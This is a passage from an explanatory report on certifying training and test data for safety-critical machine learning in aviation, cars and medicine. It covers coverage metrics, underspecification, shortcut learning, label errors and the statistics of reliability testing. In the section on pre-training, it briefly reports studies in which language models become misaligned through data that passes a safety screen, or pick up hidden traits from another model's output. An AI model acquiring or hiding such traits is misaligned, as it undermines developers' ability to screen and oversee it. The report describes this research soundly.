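| Fail | 0.50 or more | 0.40 or more |

The weather data have a divergence of 0.16, which is "moderate" on the scale. The recommended response to that rating is to collect more of the kind of data that is missing. Their V is about 0.45, which is a "fail". If *p* and *q* were swapped, the divergence would be "good".

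The two scales generally give the same data different ratings. For small mismatches, the divergence is approximately V² ÷ 2, so a divergence of 0.05, the upper end of "excellent", corresponds to a V of about 0.32, which is "poor". A developer would often get a better rating by reporting only the divergence. Stefani and colleagues prevent this by requiring both measures to be acceptable. They also say that the method cannot be used in a formal certification until the thresholds reflect how important each quantity is for safety.

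### What the collision-avoidance data showed

A quantity passes if every bin contains at least one data point and both measures are within the chosen limits, for example "good" or better. The table gives the published results for all eight quantities.

| Quantity | Bins with data | Divergence | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Vertical system* | | | |
| Difference in altitude | 90% | 1.04 (fail) | 0.168 (good) |
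| Own vertical speed | 64% | 1.55 (fail) | 0.236 (moderate) |
| Time until closest | 100% | 0.0002 (excellent) | 0.001 (excellent) |
| *Horizontal system* | | | |
| Distance | 100% | 0.024 (excellent) | 0.021 (excellent) |
| Direction of the other aircraft | 99% | 1.12 (fail) | 0.278 (moderate) |
| Difference in heading | 95% | 1.16 (fail) | 0.556 (fail) |
| Speed of the other aircraft | 100% | 0.044 (excellent) | 0.020 (excellent) |
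| Time until closest | 100% | 0.002 (excellent) | 0.006 (excellent) |

Four of the eight quantities pass. The other four fail because some of their bins are empty. Counting filled bins isn't enough, however. For example, almost every direction of the other aircraft occurs in the data, but some occur far too rarely and others far too often.

The values for V don't appear to follow the formula that Stefani and colleagues state. For distance, the published divergence of 0.024 would imply a V of about 0.22, which is "moderate", but the published V is 0.021. The discrepancy is about the size that would result if they had also divided χ² by the number of bins minus one, and a sentence in the paper's discussion suggests that they did. If so, correcting this would mean that distance is no longer "good or better", and that altitude difference, vertical speed and direction fail on V as well as on divergence.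 Independent verification of data, as in EASA's process, should catch this kind of inconsistency.

The requirement of one data point per bin is also very weak. Stefani and colleagues want to replace it with a minimum number of points, calculated from how precisely developers need to know each bin's share.

### Combinations of conditions

A system can work in rain and work at night but fail in rain at night. Developers therefore have to consider combinations of conditions, and there are usually too many to test. Ten conditions with four possible values each give 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations.

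Combinatorial testing reduces this number by looking at only a few conditions at a time. Ten conditions form 45 pairs, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, so there are 720 pairs of values to cover. Each test case covers 45 of them, one for every pair of conditions, so at least 16 cases are necessary, and a few dozen well-chosen ones are enough. EASA takes this approach in LM-16 of Issue 02, where it anticipates that developers will evaluate the trained model "with a coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters" (ODD stands for operational design domain).

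A smaller example shows what pairwise coverage misses. Suppose the runway camera has three conditions with two values each. Four test cases are enough to cover every pair of values:

| Time | Runway | Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Day | Dry | Clean |
| Day | Wet | Dirty |
| Night | Dry | Dirty |
| Night | Wet | Clean |

The table contains a wet runway at night, a dirty lens at night, and a dirty lens with a wet runway, but not all three conditions together. If reflections from a wet runway blind the camera only at night and through a dirty lens, the system will pass every test but fail when all three conditions occur together in use.

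The gap grows with the number of conditions. The ten conditions above have 7,680 combinations of three values. Thirty test cases that cover all 720 pairs can contain at most 3,600 of these three-value combinations, less than half. Developers can require coverage of all combinations of three, but then some combinations of four will be missing. Some combinations are also impossible, such as snow on a hot day, so experts have to remove them before anyone calculates coverage.

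The result also depends on how finely the developers divide each condition. With ten values per condition instead of four, there are 4,500 pairs to cover. The wording of LM-16 doesn't specify how fine the division should be.

Checking each condition separately and then checking all pairs doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a camera will work at night half the time and in rain half the time, and that rain is equally likely by day and by night. A dataset of 10,000 images could contain the following:

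| | Dry | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 1 | 4,999 |
| Night | 4,999 | 1 |

Exactly half the images show night and exactly half show rain, so both conditions match their targets. All four pairs of values are present, so pairwise coverage is complete. But rain at night should make up a quarter of the images, and only one image shows it. To detect this, the developers would also have to compare each pair's frequency with a target. Stefani and colleagues check single quantities in this study and treat pairs in separate work. They leave further analysis of how the conditions occur together outside the study's scope.

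Engineers check the distribution first and the combinations second, because adding data to correct the distribution would change which combinations are present. Adding data to fill in missing combinations also changes the distribution, so engineers may have to repeat both checks several times.

### Data requirements for cars

The car industry has its own AI safety specification, ISO/PAS 8800. In *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025), Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm describe how to apply it to data. They say that existing standards give only high-level guidance, and they want to turn the properties that ISO/PAS 8800 sets out for datasets into measurable requirements. They include a worked example in which safety analysis leads to such requirements.

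Engineers start from a possible accident and derive a measurable requirement for the data. In a hypothetical example, they find that a car might brake too late for a pedestrian who is partly hidden behind a parked van at night. They then require the training and test data to include at least 5,000 different pedestrians in the dark, each between 40% and 80% hidden. To show that the data meet this requirement, they count the labels and have a second person check a random sample of them.

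This approach has an advantage over starting from a general list of what the domain contains, as Vonderhaar and colleagues did, because the danger determines which combinations matter. However, the analysis doesn't explain why the number should be 5,000 rather than 500, and it can only produce requirements for accidents the engineers think of.

Engineers need to count different objects because a car's camera may record the same pedestrian hundreds of times in a few seconds. Abbaspour and colleagues list a minimum number of unique objects among the usual requirements for driving datasets, along with requirements for weather, lighting, type of road and the countries where the recordings are made.

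Carmakers also keep updating their datasets. A company collects cases that its model got wrong on the road, has them relabelled, retrains the model and sends the new version to the cars. Abbaspour and colleagues call this cycle a data flywheel. Tesla has gathered data from more than nine billion miles of supervised driving in this way. Waymo uses a second model to flag poor driving in more than 100 million miles of autonomous trips, then trains on those situations in a simulator.

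A data flywheel can find gaps that developers didn't list in advance, such as an unusual vehicle that confuses the model. But each cycle produces a new dataset and a new model, so evidence about one version doesn't automatically apply to the next. EASA's Issue 02 doesn't allow models to keep learning in service, and it requires developers to keep the datasets used for each finished model under version control. A carmaker could combine the two approaches by freezing each version and repeating the data checks before releasing it.

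Other models often label the data in such pipelines. EASA says that a company may not need to have an AI tool formally qualified if someone independently verifies all of its output, but does need to if the company relies on the output without such checks in safety-related work. So if nobody reviews the automatic labels, preparing the data also raises the question of whether to trust a model without review.

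### What the AI Act requires of data

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires the training, validation and test data for high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the system's intended purpose. The data must also take account of the place and setting in which people will use the system. A hospital's X-ray model may therefore need data from patients and machines like the hospital's own.

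Article 10 requires data to be complete only "to the best extent possible". This matches what developers can realistically show, since they can only judge completeness against a list of conditions that someone has written. The article gives no thresholds or statistical methods.

Developers must also examine the data for biases likely to affect people's health and safety. In the text Waller quotes in his slides, this applies "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations", as they do in a data flywheel. If a model fails to detect some cyclists and the software flags only low-confidence cases, those cyclists may never appear in the new training data.

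EASA is writing the binding rules that will apply Article 10 to aviation. Its plan for that work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, states that the work will build on Issue 02, so objectives such as DA-04 and DM-08 are likely to influence the rules.

### Who signs off on the data?

In aviation, the company that applies for approval does most of the checking. Its experts review the operational design domain, and its quality assurance staff, who must have a degree of independence that EASA requires, confirm that everyone followed the process. The authority then examines the evidence as part of its decision on the whole product. EASA suggests that authorities ask how a company selected, labelled and protected its data and whether the data are representative. It also advises authorities to consider which evidence they can review directly and which may need an independent assessment.

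Under the AI Act, the developers of many high-risk systems assess their own compliance. Some products, such as certain medical devices, already need approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that checks products before sale. For these products, the notified body also assesses whether they meet the AI requirements, and it can get access to the training and test data if necessary. ISO/PAS 8800 leaves it to the manufacturer to justify its data.

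None of these three frameworks provides for an authority to certify a dataset separately from the product or system that uses it. Issue 02 concerns the approval of products, parts and appliances, and Article 10 applies to the data of a particular AI system. A separate certificate would also have limited use, because the same data can be adequate for one purpose and inadequate for another. EASA gives the example of a developer who has a function approved for one airport and wants to use it at another. The developer has to define the new range of conditions, collect and label data for it, and verify the datasets again, even if the model's task and design stay the same.

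## Why can a model trained on certified data still fail?

Suppose a company has done everything EASA asks of its data. To trust the model on that basis, the company must also accept the third premise of Vonderhaar and colleagues, that models "embody what they are trained with". The National Academies similarly write that machine-learning components "are specified by their training data". If these claims were literally true, two models trained on the same data would behave the same way.

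### Same data, different models

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, a team mostly from Google, tested this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, which fixes the random choices in training, such as the model's starting values. The team also took BiT, a larger model already trained on other images, and trained it further on ImageNet 30 times with different starting values.

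They then gave all the models two stress tests, which check behaviour that an ordinary test doesn't cover. ImageNet-C contains the ordinary test photographs, distorted by software. ObjectNet contains new photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
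|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

As researchers expected, all the models did worse on the harder images. The new finding was how much the copies differed from one another. On pixelated images, the spread between copies of ResNet-50 was more than 20 times as large as on ordinary ones. A copy's ordinary test score did little to predict how well it would handle distortion. On ObjectNet the spread was only about twice as large, but two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers for 51% of the images on average, compared with 25% for ordinary images of the same kinds of object.

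D'Amour and colleagues call this problem underspecification. Many models can fit the training data and pass the ordinary test, and the training procedure returns one of them more or less arbitrarily.

They found signs of it in medicine too. Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease performed similarly on the four camera types in the training data but differed more on a fifth type that was missing from it. Two of the copies also had similar confidence scores for the first four types and markedly different ones for the fifth. In another experiment, the accuracy of ten copies of a model for skin conditions varied on one skin type by more than chance would easily explain. The variation on other skin types could have been noise, and the team describes these results as exploratory.

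Later work narrowed the finding. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a small image classifier 60,000 times and split the test images in half. The quarter of the copies that did best on the first half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the second, so most of the differences in ordinary test scores were luck. Jordan estimated that the copies' true accuracy on images of the same kind had a standard deviation of 0.03 points. For a larger model trained on ImageNet, the standard deviation was also 0.03 points, but it was 0.26 points on sketches of the same objects.

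The training data largely determine a model's average accuracy on similar cases, but they constrain its accuracy on unfamiliar cases less.

Even on similar cases, two models with the same average performance can disagree about a particular patient. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 50 copies of each of four types of network on each of five kinds of medical image. The copies differed only in the starting values of their last layer. The share of test cases whose diagnosis depended on the copy ranged from 1.2% to 50% across networks and kinds of image.

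The 50% figure counts every case on which at least one of the 50 copies disagrees, so two copies chosen at random would disagree less often. It also comes from the smallest dataset, which has 546 breast ultrasound images for training and 156 for testing. With so few test images, the researchers' conservative statistical test could not distinguish a model that was wrong on 9.6% of them from one that was wrong on 21%.

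Some models are much more sensitive to the seed than others. *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026) took four models already trained on chest X-rays and trained each further with three new seeds. Two hardly changed. For the most sensitive one, the average score fell from 0.616 to 0.579, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. When a hospital compares two vendors' models, the difference it finds may therefore come from lucky or unlucky seeds. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) includes this variation when calculating how likely such a comparison is to mislead.

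Developers can check the training process as well as the data. They can train several copies of the model, compare them on stress tests and keep one that passes. D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of stress test: testing subgroups separately, testing on data that differ from the training data in a known way, and changing one thing in an image to see whether the answer changes when it shouldn't.

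They can also keep all the copies. Lockfisch and colleagues accept an answer only when all the copies give it, and would refer the other cases to a person. This is a reject option that doesn't depend on a single model's confidence. For most datasets and networks, it made the answers more consistent, though fewer cases got an automatic decision. However, all the copies can give the same wrong answer, as happened with some of the chest X-rays. Lockfisch and colleagues suspect that the copies had all learned the same bias.

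### Fog that appears only with tow trucks

Shortcut learning can cause all copies of a model to make the same mistake. A model learns a shortcut when it relies on a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to it. For example, if most X-rays of patients with COVID-19 come from one hospital and most other X-rays come from another, a model can score well by recognising the hospital. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) cites a 2021 study in which COVID-19 classifiers had learned traces of how hospitals took the images instead of signs of disease.

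A dataset can contain a shortcut even if it includes everything on the developers' list. Here is an invented dataset of 300 images:

| | Clear | Rain | Fog | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tow trucks | 60 | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| Fire engines | 80 | 20 | 0 | 100 |
| Police cars | 80 | 20 | 0 | 100 |
| Total | 220 | 60 | 20 | 300 |

Every type of vehicle and every kind of weather appears in the data, so they pass a check that counts one label at a time, like the one Vonderhaar and colleagues used. But fog appears only with tow trucks. A model could learn to recognise vehicles by their shape, or it could learn to answer "tow truck" whenever there is fog and use the shape only in other weather. Both rules give the right answer for every image in the table, and for every test image if the test data have the same gap. The second rule may be easier to learn, because fog hides the shape.

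On the road, a model with the second rule would classify a fire engine in fog as a tow truck. If all three types of vehicle were equally common in fog, the model would misclassify two thirds of the vehicles in those conditions.

A pairwise check finds this problem, because it shows that the data contain no fire engines or police cars in fog. The developers then collect more images and record the time of day as well. To keep the next table small, it has only two types of vehicle. The developers want half the images to show tow trucks, a fifth to show fog and a fifth to be taken at night, with no connection between the three. They end up with these 1,000 images:

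| | Clear day | Clear night | Foggy day | Foggy night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tow trucks | 340 | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| Fire engines | 300 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Training data can contain every pair of conditions as often as planned and still teach a model a false rule. Suppose a dataset has the planned 100 tow trucks and 100 fire engines in fog, 100 of each at night, and 40 images of foggy nights. If all 40 foggy nights show tow trucks, when half should show fire engines, the data would still pass a check on the frequency of every pair, but a model can learn that a vehicle on a foggy night is always a tow truck.

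Checking all combinations of three conditions would reveal the gap, but a combination of four can hide a shortcut in the same way.

A model can rely on cues that nobody has labelled, and counting the labelled examples in a dataset won't reveal them. D'Amour and colleagues describe a model for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. Someone listing the kinds of skin disease would have no reason to include ink. Because the marks reflected the doctors' judgement, using them improved the model's score on images collected in the same way. Collecting more of these images would have strengthened the shortcut.

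If developers suspect a cue, they can break its link with the answer by adding training images such as fire engines on foggy nights. They can also test whether the model uses the cue by adding fog to a clear picture of a fire engine and seeing whether the answer changes to "tow truck". Such tests matter because a model may contain information about a cue without using it. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, warns that finding information about the hospital in a model's internal values does not prove that its diagnoses depend on the hospital.

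Finding unsuspected shortcuts is harder. According to the National Academies, explanations can help uncover them but take a lot of work. Methods that learn causes instead of correlations often need controlled experiments, which may be difficult in safety-critical settings.

Tests on independently collected data can expose a shortcut that nobody suspected, because an accidental link at one hospital may not exist at another. Developers often skip these tests. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025), which drew on a literature review and several rounds of expert consultation, lists the lack of tests on data from other institutions, periods or populations among the common flaws in surgical AI. Such a test can still miss a shortcut that both hospitals share. For example, if doctors at both draw ink around suspicious lesions, a model that relies on the ink can still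 pass.

### Hazards that nobody listed

Vonderhaar and colleagues knew that their list lacked rain and snow. A hazard that none of the experts has thought of is more dangerous, because developers usually build the training data and the test data from the same list. The hazard is then missing from both, so the data can pass every check and the model can get a high score without ever learning about it. According to the National Academies, a key challenge for designers is that they can't easily anticipate how new things will enter a system's surroundings.

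ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, covers dangers that arise when nothing has broken, including scenarios the designers did not know about when they built the system. In *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems*, Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) describe the difficulty as an algorithm working as its developers trained it to but not as they intended. They found that the version of the standard they reviewed had no strict criteria for problems such as inputs unlike the training data.

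Developers can get some idea of what their list of situations leaves out by collecting data without using the list. A carmaker could pick 1,000 moments at random from ordinary driving and have people look for anything that doesn't fit the list. If they find nothing, unlisted situations probably make up less than 0.3% of driving. Nobody has to think of those situations in advance, but the reviewers do have to notice when something doesn't fit. Even 0.3% of all driving is also a large amount.

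### Wrong labels

A check that counts labels is reliable only if the labels are right. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) estimated in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* that, on average, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong in the test sets of ten widely used datasets. For ImageNet, the estimate was about 6%.

In medicine, the right label may be unclear. The X-ray collection that Lockfisch and colleagues used marks some findings as uncertain. They followed an established rule and counted an uncertain label as "present" for fluid in the lungs but as "absent" for an enlarged heart. After that step, a query can't separate uncertain findings from definite ones.

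Wrong labels in the test data limit what a test can show. Suppose 3% of the labels in a yes-or-no test are wrong, and a model's true error rate is 0.1%. If its errors are independent of the wrong labels, the model will disagree with about 3.1% of the labels. A second model that has learned to make exactly the same mistakes as the labellers would have a measured error rate of zero and a true error rate of 3%. The test would rank the second model first, although it makes 30 times as many errors.

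The second model is plausible. If radiologists regularly overlook a certain kind of small tumour, they will label it as normal in both the training and test data, and the model will learn to do the same. Asking another radiologist to check the labels may not help, because she may overlook the same tumours. Labels based on later biopsies or patient outcomes would be better evidence, but they take longer to collect.

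Models can help find suspicious labels. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) looks for cases whose labels a group of equally good models all fail to predict. Correcting such labels can also make the models agree more often about similar cases, which reduces the problem of underspecification. But a rare disease with a correct label can look just like a mistake, so an expert should examine a suspicious case before anyone changes its label or removes it. The method also can't find a mistake that all the models have learned.

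### Conditions that change after approval

Certification compares the data with the conditions of use at a particular time. The National Academies write that the distribution of cases inevitably changes in real applications, while traditional machine learning assumes that it stays the same. For example, a hospital may buy a new type of camera. The copies of the eye-disease model show that the old data don't determine how a model will respond to it.

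A model's results can change even if every new image looks like those in the training data. Model B from the start of the report missed 1% of the sick patients and flagged about 4% of the healthy ones. If an outbreak raises the number of sick patients from 200 to 1,000 in 10,000 and the error rates stay the same, the model will miss 10 sick patients instead of 2.

| | Before the outbreak | During the outbreak |
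|---|---|---|
| Sick patients | 200 | 1,000 |
| Sick, reported normal | 2 | 10 |
| All normal reports | 9,402 | about 8,640 |
| Wrong normal reports | 1 in 4,700 | 1 in 860 |
| Patients flagged | 598 | about 1,360 |

The model and its error rates are the same, but a normal report is now more than five times as likely to be wrong. If the hospital had released normal reports unread because fewer than one in 4,000 was wrong, that reason would no longer hold. The hospital could detect this change quite easily by monitoring the number of patients flagged, which has more than doubled, but other changes can be harder to detect.

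Developers can also try to prepare a model for change in advance. The National Academies discuss methods that aim for acceptable performance across a range of conditions instead of the best performance under one, but the resulting model can be so cautious that it performs poorly. The National Academies expect better results from systems that combine several models or switch between them as conditions change.

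### Data that developers can't inspect

Many developers start with a pre-trained model, which has already learned from a large general dataset, and train it further on their own examples. This method, called transfer learning, needs far fewer of their own examples than training from scratch. But the finished model depends on both datasets, and the developers may be able to inspect only their own.

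Vonderhaar and colleagues' detectors were pre-trained on other images, so the ontology check covered only part of their training data. Nobody checked the pre-training images for fog, and those images may explain why the detector trained without fog still got six foggy images right. Leaving fog out of the second dataset doesn't guarantee that a model has never seen it.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested how long the influence of the first dataset lasts in language models, using models trained from scratch on varying amounts of text about AI systems that behave well or badly. More text about well-behaved AI reduced the models' score for misaligned behaviour (behaviour that conflicts with their developers' intentions) from 45% to 9%. Further training weakened these effects but did not remove them. The experiment didn't involve medical images or road vehicles, but it shows that a developer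 can't assume a carefully checked second dataset will overwrite the first.

Testing can partly make up for missing information about the first dataset. The review of medical image models describes an experiment on UNI, a pre-trained model for images of tissue samples. The hospital an image came from could be predicted from UNI's internal values with a score of 0.948, where 0.5 is guessing. An additional processing step lowered this score to 0.579, while the score for detecting disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. The step therefore removed most of the unwanted information without requiring access to UNI's training data. But the researcher had to know what to look for, and the review warns that such a step can also remove medically important differences between hospitals.

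Inspecting the data would not catch every problem either. In 2025, researchers in a fellowship programme at Anthropic reported that a model can pick up a trait from another model's output even when that output has nothing to do with the trait. For example, a model came to prefer owls after training on number sequences generated by a model that preferred owls, although a person reading the numbers would have found nothing about owls. This happened only when both models had started from the same pre-trained model.

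*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, Anthropic, October 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

Researchers are trying to improve such screening by studying how data affect a model. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) calculates how each example would change the model's internal numbers, which can reveal similar effects from examples with very different content. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) forecasts how the data will change a model's behaviour and uses the forecasts to choose which examples to remove. Removing them often reduced misalignment, even in a dataset that had already passed OpenAI's filter for training data. Both methods were developed for language models, which can misbehave in many more ways than a model that only answers "normal" or "abnormal".

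### Are certified data necessary or sufficient?

Certified training data are not enough to justify trusting a model. The dataset with 1,000 images of tow trucks and fire engines would pass a check of every condition and every pair of conditions, but a model trained on it could still misidentify every fire engine on a foggy night.

They are not strictly necessary either. Suppose a hospital gets a model from a vendor who won't reveal the training data. The hospital tests it on 50,000 of its own recent patients, whose diagnoses it has since confirmed, and the model misses almost nobody. The hospital has a good reason to trust the model on similar patients, whatever the vendor trained it on. A gap in the training data doesn't always lead to failure, as the pedestrian detector showed with wheelchair users. The law can still require evidence about the training data, as Article 10 of the AI Act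 does for high-risk systems.

The hospital's test result would mean little if those 50,000 patients were unlike its future patients or if many of the diagnoses were wrong. Trust based on measured performance therefore requires someone to check the test data's origin, labels and coverage. Data certification methods also apply to test data, where they support a direct measurement of the model's errors.

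Evidence about the training data is most useful where there are few test cases. If only five of the 50,000 test patients had a certain rare disease, the hospital could not reliably estimate how often the model misses it, even if the model got all five right. The hospital would have some further reason for confidence if it knew that the training data contained 500 well-labelled cases from several hospitals. If it knew there were none, it would have a reason to send such patients to a radiologist.

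The fourth step of Vonderhaar and colleagues' argument, which infers that a model is trustworthy because its training data are complete, is therefore too strong. Complete training data make a good model more likely, but experts can stop reviewing its decisions only if the finished model performs well enough in the conditions where people will use it.

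## What else must be shown before decisions go unreviewed?

A developer who can't rely on explanations or certified training data can still measure how often the finished system is wrong. The philosopher Alex John London argues that medicine already works this way. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain, and nobody is sure how lithium stabilises mood, but doctors use both drugs because experience and trials show that they help.

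Theories can also mislead doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. London concludes that demonstrated accuracy matters more than explanation, and that hospitals should use a model only for the tasks it has been tested on. *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models* adds that doctors may reject a good model because an explanation conflicts with what they expect.

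### What a trial can establish

Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on whether medical AI must be explainable. They found no consensus, and they describe London as a figurehead of one side.

One objection to his argument is that a trial covers only the conditions in which it took place. Grote (2023) points out in *The Allure of Simplicity* that researchers often assume a drug's effect in a trial carries over to similar patients elsewhere, but that a model can do much worse in another hospital in the same city. A model for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed eye specialists during development, but poor lighting at a hospital in Thailand made many images impossible to grade.

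Blackman and Veerapen reply that this is a problem with the model and its data, which explaining its output wouldn't solve. A doctor can compare a patient with the people in the training data even if the model is a black box. But they defend black boxes only as aids to a doctor, and find the case against autonomous ones compelling.

Most trials have also tested AI as an aid. Of the seven randomised trials in real clinics that a 2020 commentary counted, six tested AI that assisted a doctor (Genin and Grote, 2021, *Randomized Controlled Trials in Medical AI*). The seventh tested an AI alone on childhood cataracts and found it less accurate than senior consultants, although an earlier study using existing data had favoured the AI. A trial in which doctors use a model can't show what would happen without them, because they may have caught some of its errors. A hospital that wants to release normal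 reports unread therefore needs a trial of that arrangement.

### How many error-free cases are enough?

Suppose a model fails at an unknown rate *p*, and its failures are independent of one another. The chance that it makes *n* decisions without a failure is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*np*) when *p* is small.

This chance is 5% when *np* is about 3. If a model has made *n* decisions without a failure, its developers can therefore say with 95% confidence that

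*p* < 3 ÷ *n*.

Showing that a model fails less than once in 10,000 decisions requires about 30,000 test decisions without a failure. If the true failure rate were one in 10,000 or higher, the model would complete a test this long without failing at most 5% of the time.

A test with a few failures can still succeed if it is longer.

| Failures in the test | Decisions needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
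|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 105,000 |

Developers have to choose the test's length in advance, because they can't claim 95% confidence if they keep extending it until the model passes. The model also has to be much better than the requirement to have a good chance of passing. A model that fails once in 20,000 decisions has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 without a failure, and one that fails once in 100,000 has a 74% chance.

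The calculation also requires the test cases to be independent and representative. Ten X-rays of one patient count for much less than X-rays of ten patients, and a test on adults provides no bound for children.

Developers can measure how often a model misses a disease only on patients who have it. To show that it misses fewer than 1% of them, they need about 300 such patients and no misses. If 2% of patients have the disease, they have to collect about 15,000 X-rays. If one in 10,000 has it, they need three million, or a special collection of cases from many hospitals.

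### Why testing can't reach the rates that aircraft need

Critical systems on civil airliners are usually required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that this requirement is less extreme than it sounds. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

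By the formula above, showing this rate would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. Running many copies at once doesn't help enough. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a ten-hour flight. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average to appear.

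Testing is more practical for systems that receive few inputs in use and can process them quickly. If a system gets one input a month in use and each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's formula gives a test time of only 16 days. An X-ray model can process stored images much faster than patients arrive, but someone has to establish the right answer for every image, and this often takes far longer than running the model.

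Simulation can make tests longer. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini revisited the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, writing that cheaper computers had made very extensive simulated testing feasible. The main doubt is then whether the simulator is realistic and whether the software that checks the test results is correct.

Developers also have evidence from before the test, such as their own record with similar products. Littlewood and Strigini calculated how much this can add. For someone who starts with no opinion about a system, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours after *t*₀ hours without a failure is

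*t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*).

After a system runs for 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, the chance that it will run another 1,000 without one is only 50%. An engineer who concludes from such a test that the system will probably run for a million hours must have believed almost as much before the test began.

A good track record rarely justifies such a strong belief. If a company's method has succeeded in all of its last *n* projects, and nothing else is known about the method, the chance that the next project succeeds is (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). After ten successes, this is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance of failure. Even this estimate assumes that the new project is as similar to the old ones as they were to each other.

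Correcting errors as they appear is also slow. In one command and control system, the total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Testers find the frequent faults first and are left with the rare ones. A correction can introduce a new fault, so a developer who retrains a model can't simply add the error-free cases from before the retraining to those from after it.

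Mathematical proof could in principle replace some testing, but according to the National Academies, methods for proving properties of neural networks don't scale to large networks. Nobody has a formal definition of "there is a car in this image", so it is also unclear how to write down the property to be proved.

An aircraft manufacturer can't verify a rate of one failure in a billion hours by testing, although a hospital can verify a rate of one wrong report in 10,000 that way. Engineers can instead reduce how reliable the model needs to be by letting it decline some cases or by adding simpler software that limits the damage it can do.

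### Letting the model decline a case

Vonderhaar and colleagues distinguish two reasons for a model to refer a case under the reject option. In ambiguity rejection, the model can't match the input to a known answer, for example because the image is blurred. In novelty rejection, the input is unlike anything in the training data, such as a child's X-ray given to a model trained on adults.

For ambiguous cases, developers usually set a threshold on the model's confidence. They judge the result by two numbers:

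coverage = cases the model decides ÷ all cases

selective risk = wrong decisions ÷ cases the model decides

The table shows both for an invented model that would get 300 of 10,000 cases wrong if it had to decide them all.

| Confidence needed to decide | Cases decided | Wrong decisions | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 300 | 100% | 3.0% |
| 0.80 | 9,000 | 90 | 90% | 1.0% |
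| 0.95 | 7,500 | 15 | 75% | 0.2% |
| 0.99 | 5,000 | 5 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 0.999 | 3,000 | 3 | 30% | 0.1% |

At a threshold of 0.95, the model decides 7,500 of the 10,000 cases and gets 15 of them wrong. It refers the other 2,500, which include 285 of its 300 errors.

This also makes human review more useful. If a radiologist reviews all 10,000 cases and corrects 60% of the model's errors, she still adds more errors than she removes if she overturns more than about 1.9% of its correct decisions. If she reviews only the 2,500 referred cases, where 11% of the model's answers are wrong, she can overturn up to about 7.7% of the correct ones before this happens. The referred cases may be harder for her too, so she might correct fewer than 60% of the errors in them.

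Raising the threshold from 0.99 to 0.999 means the model makes 2,000 fewer decisions, but it does not lower the selective risk. In the three remaining errors, the model is almost certain and wrong. Developers should also measure the risk again on new cases after they choose a threshold, because they may have picked one that did well by luck. Five errors in 5,000 new decisions would show only that the selective risk is below about 0.21%, with 95% confidence.

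Real confidence scores can be much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones than those in this table, as they were in the chest X-ray study by Chapagai and colleagues.

Referral works better on simpler tasks. *Operationalizing the R4VR-Framework* (2025) describes an experiment at Furtwangen University in Germany in which researchers trained two different networks to recognise four kinds of defect in photographs of steel surfaces. The system warns the operator when the networks disagree or when the uncertainty is too high. The researchers estimate uncertainty by running a network several times with random parts switched off and measuring how much its answers vary. Fewer than 0.1% of the images were misclassified without triggering a warning.

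That 0.1% is a share of all images, so the selective risk is higher. If the system referred half of the images, up to 0.2% of its own decisions could be wrong. The researchers also used an existing collection of photographs and have not yet deployed the system in a factory.

### Choosing the threshold with a guarantee

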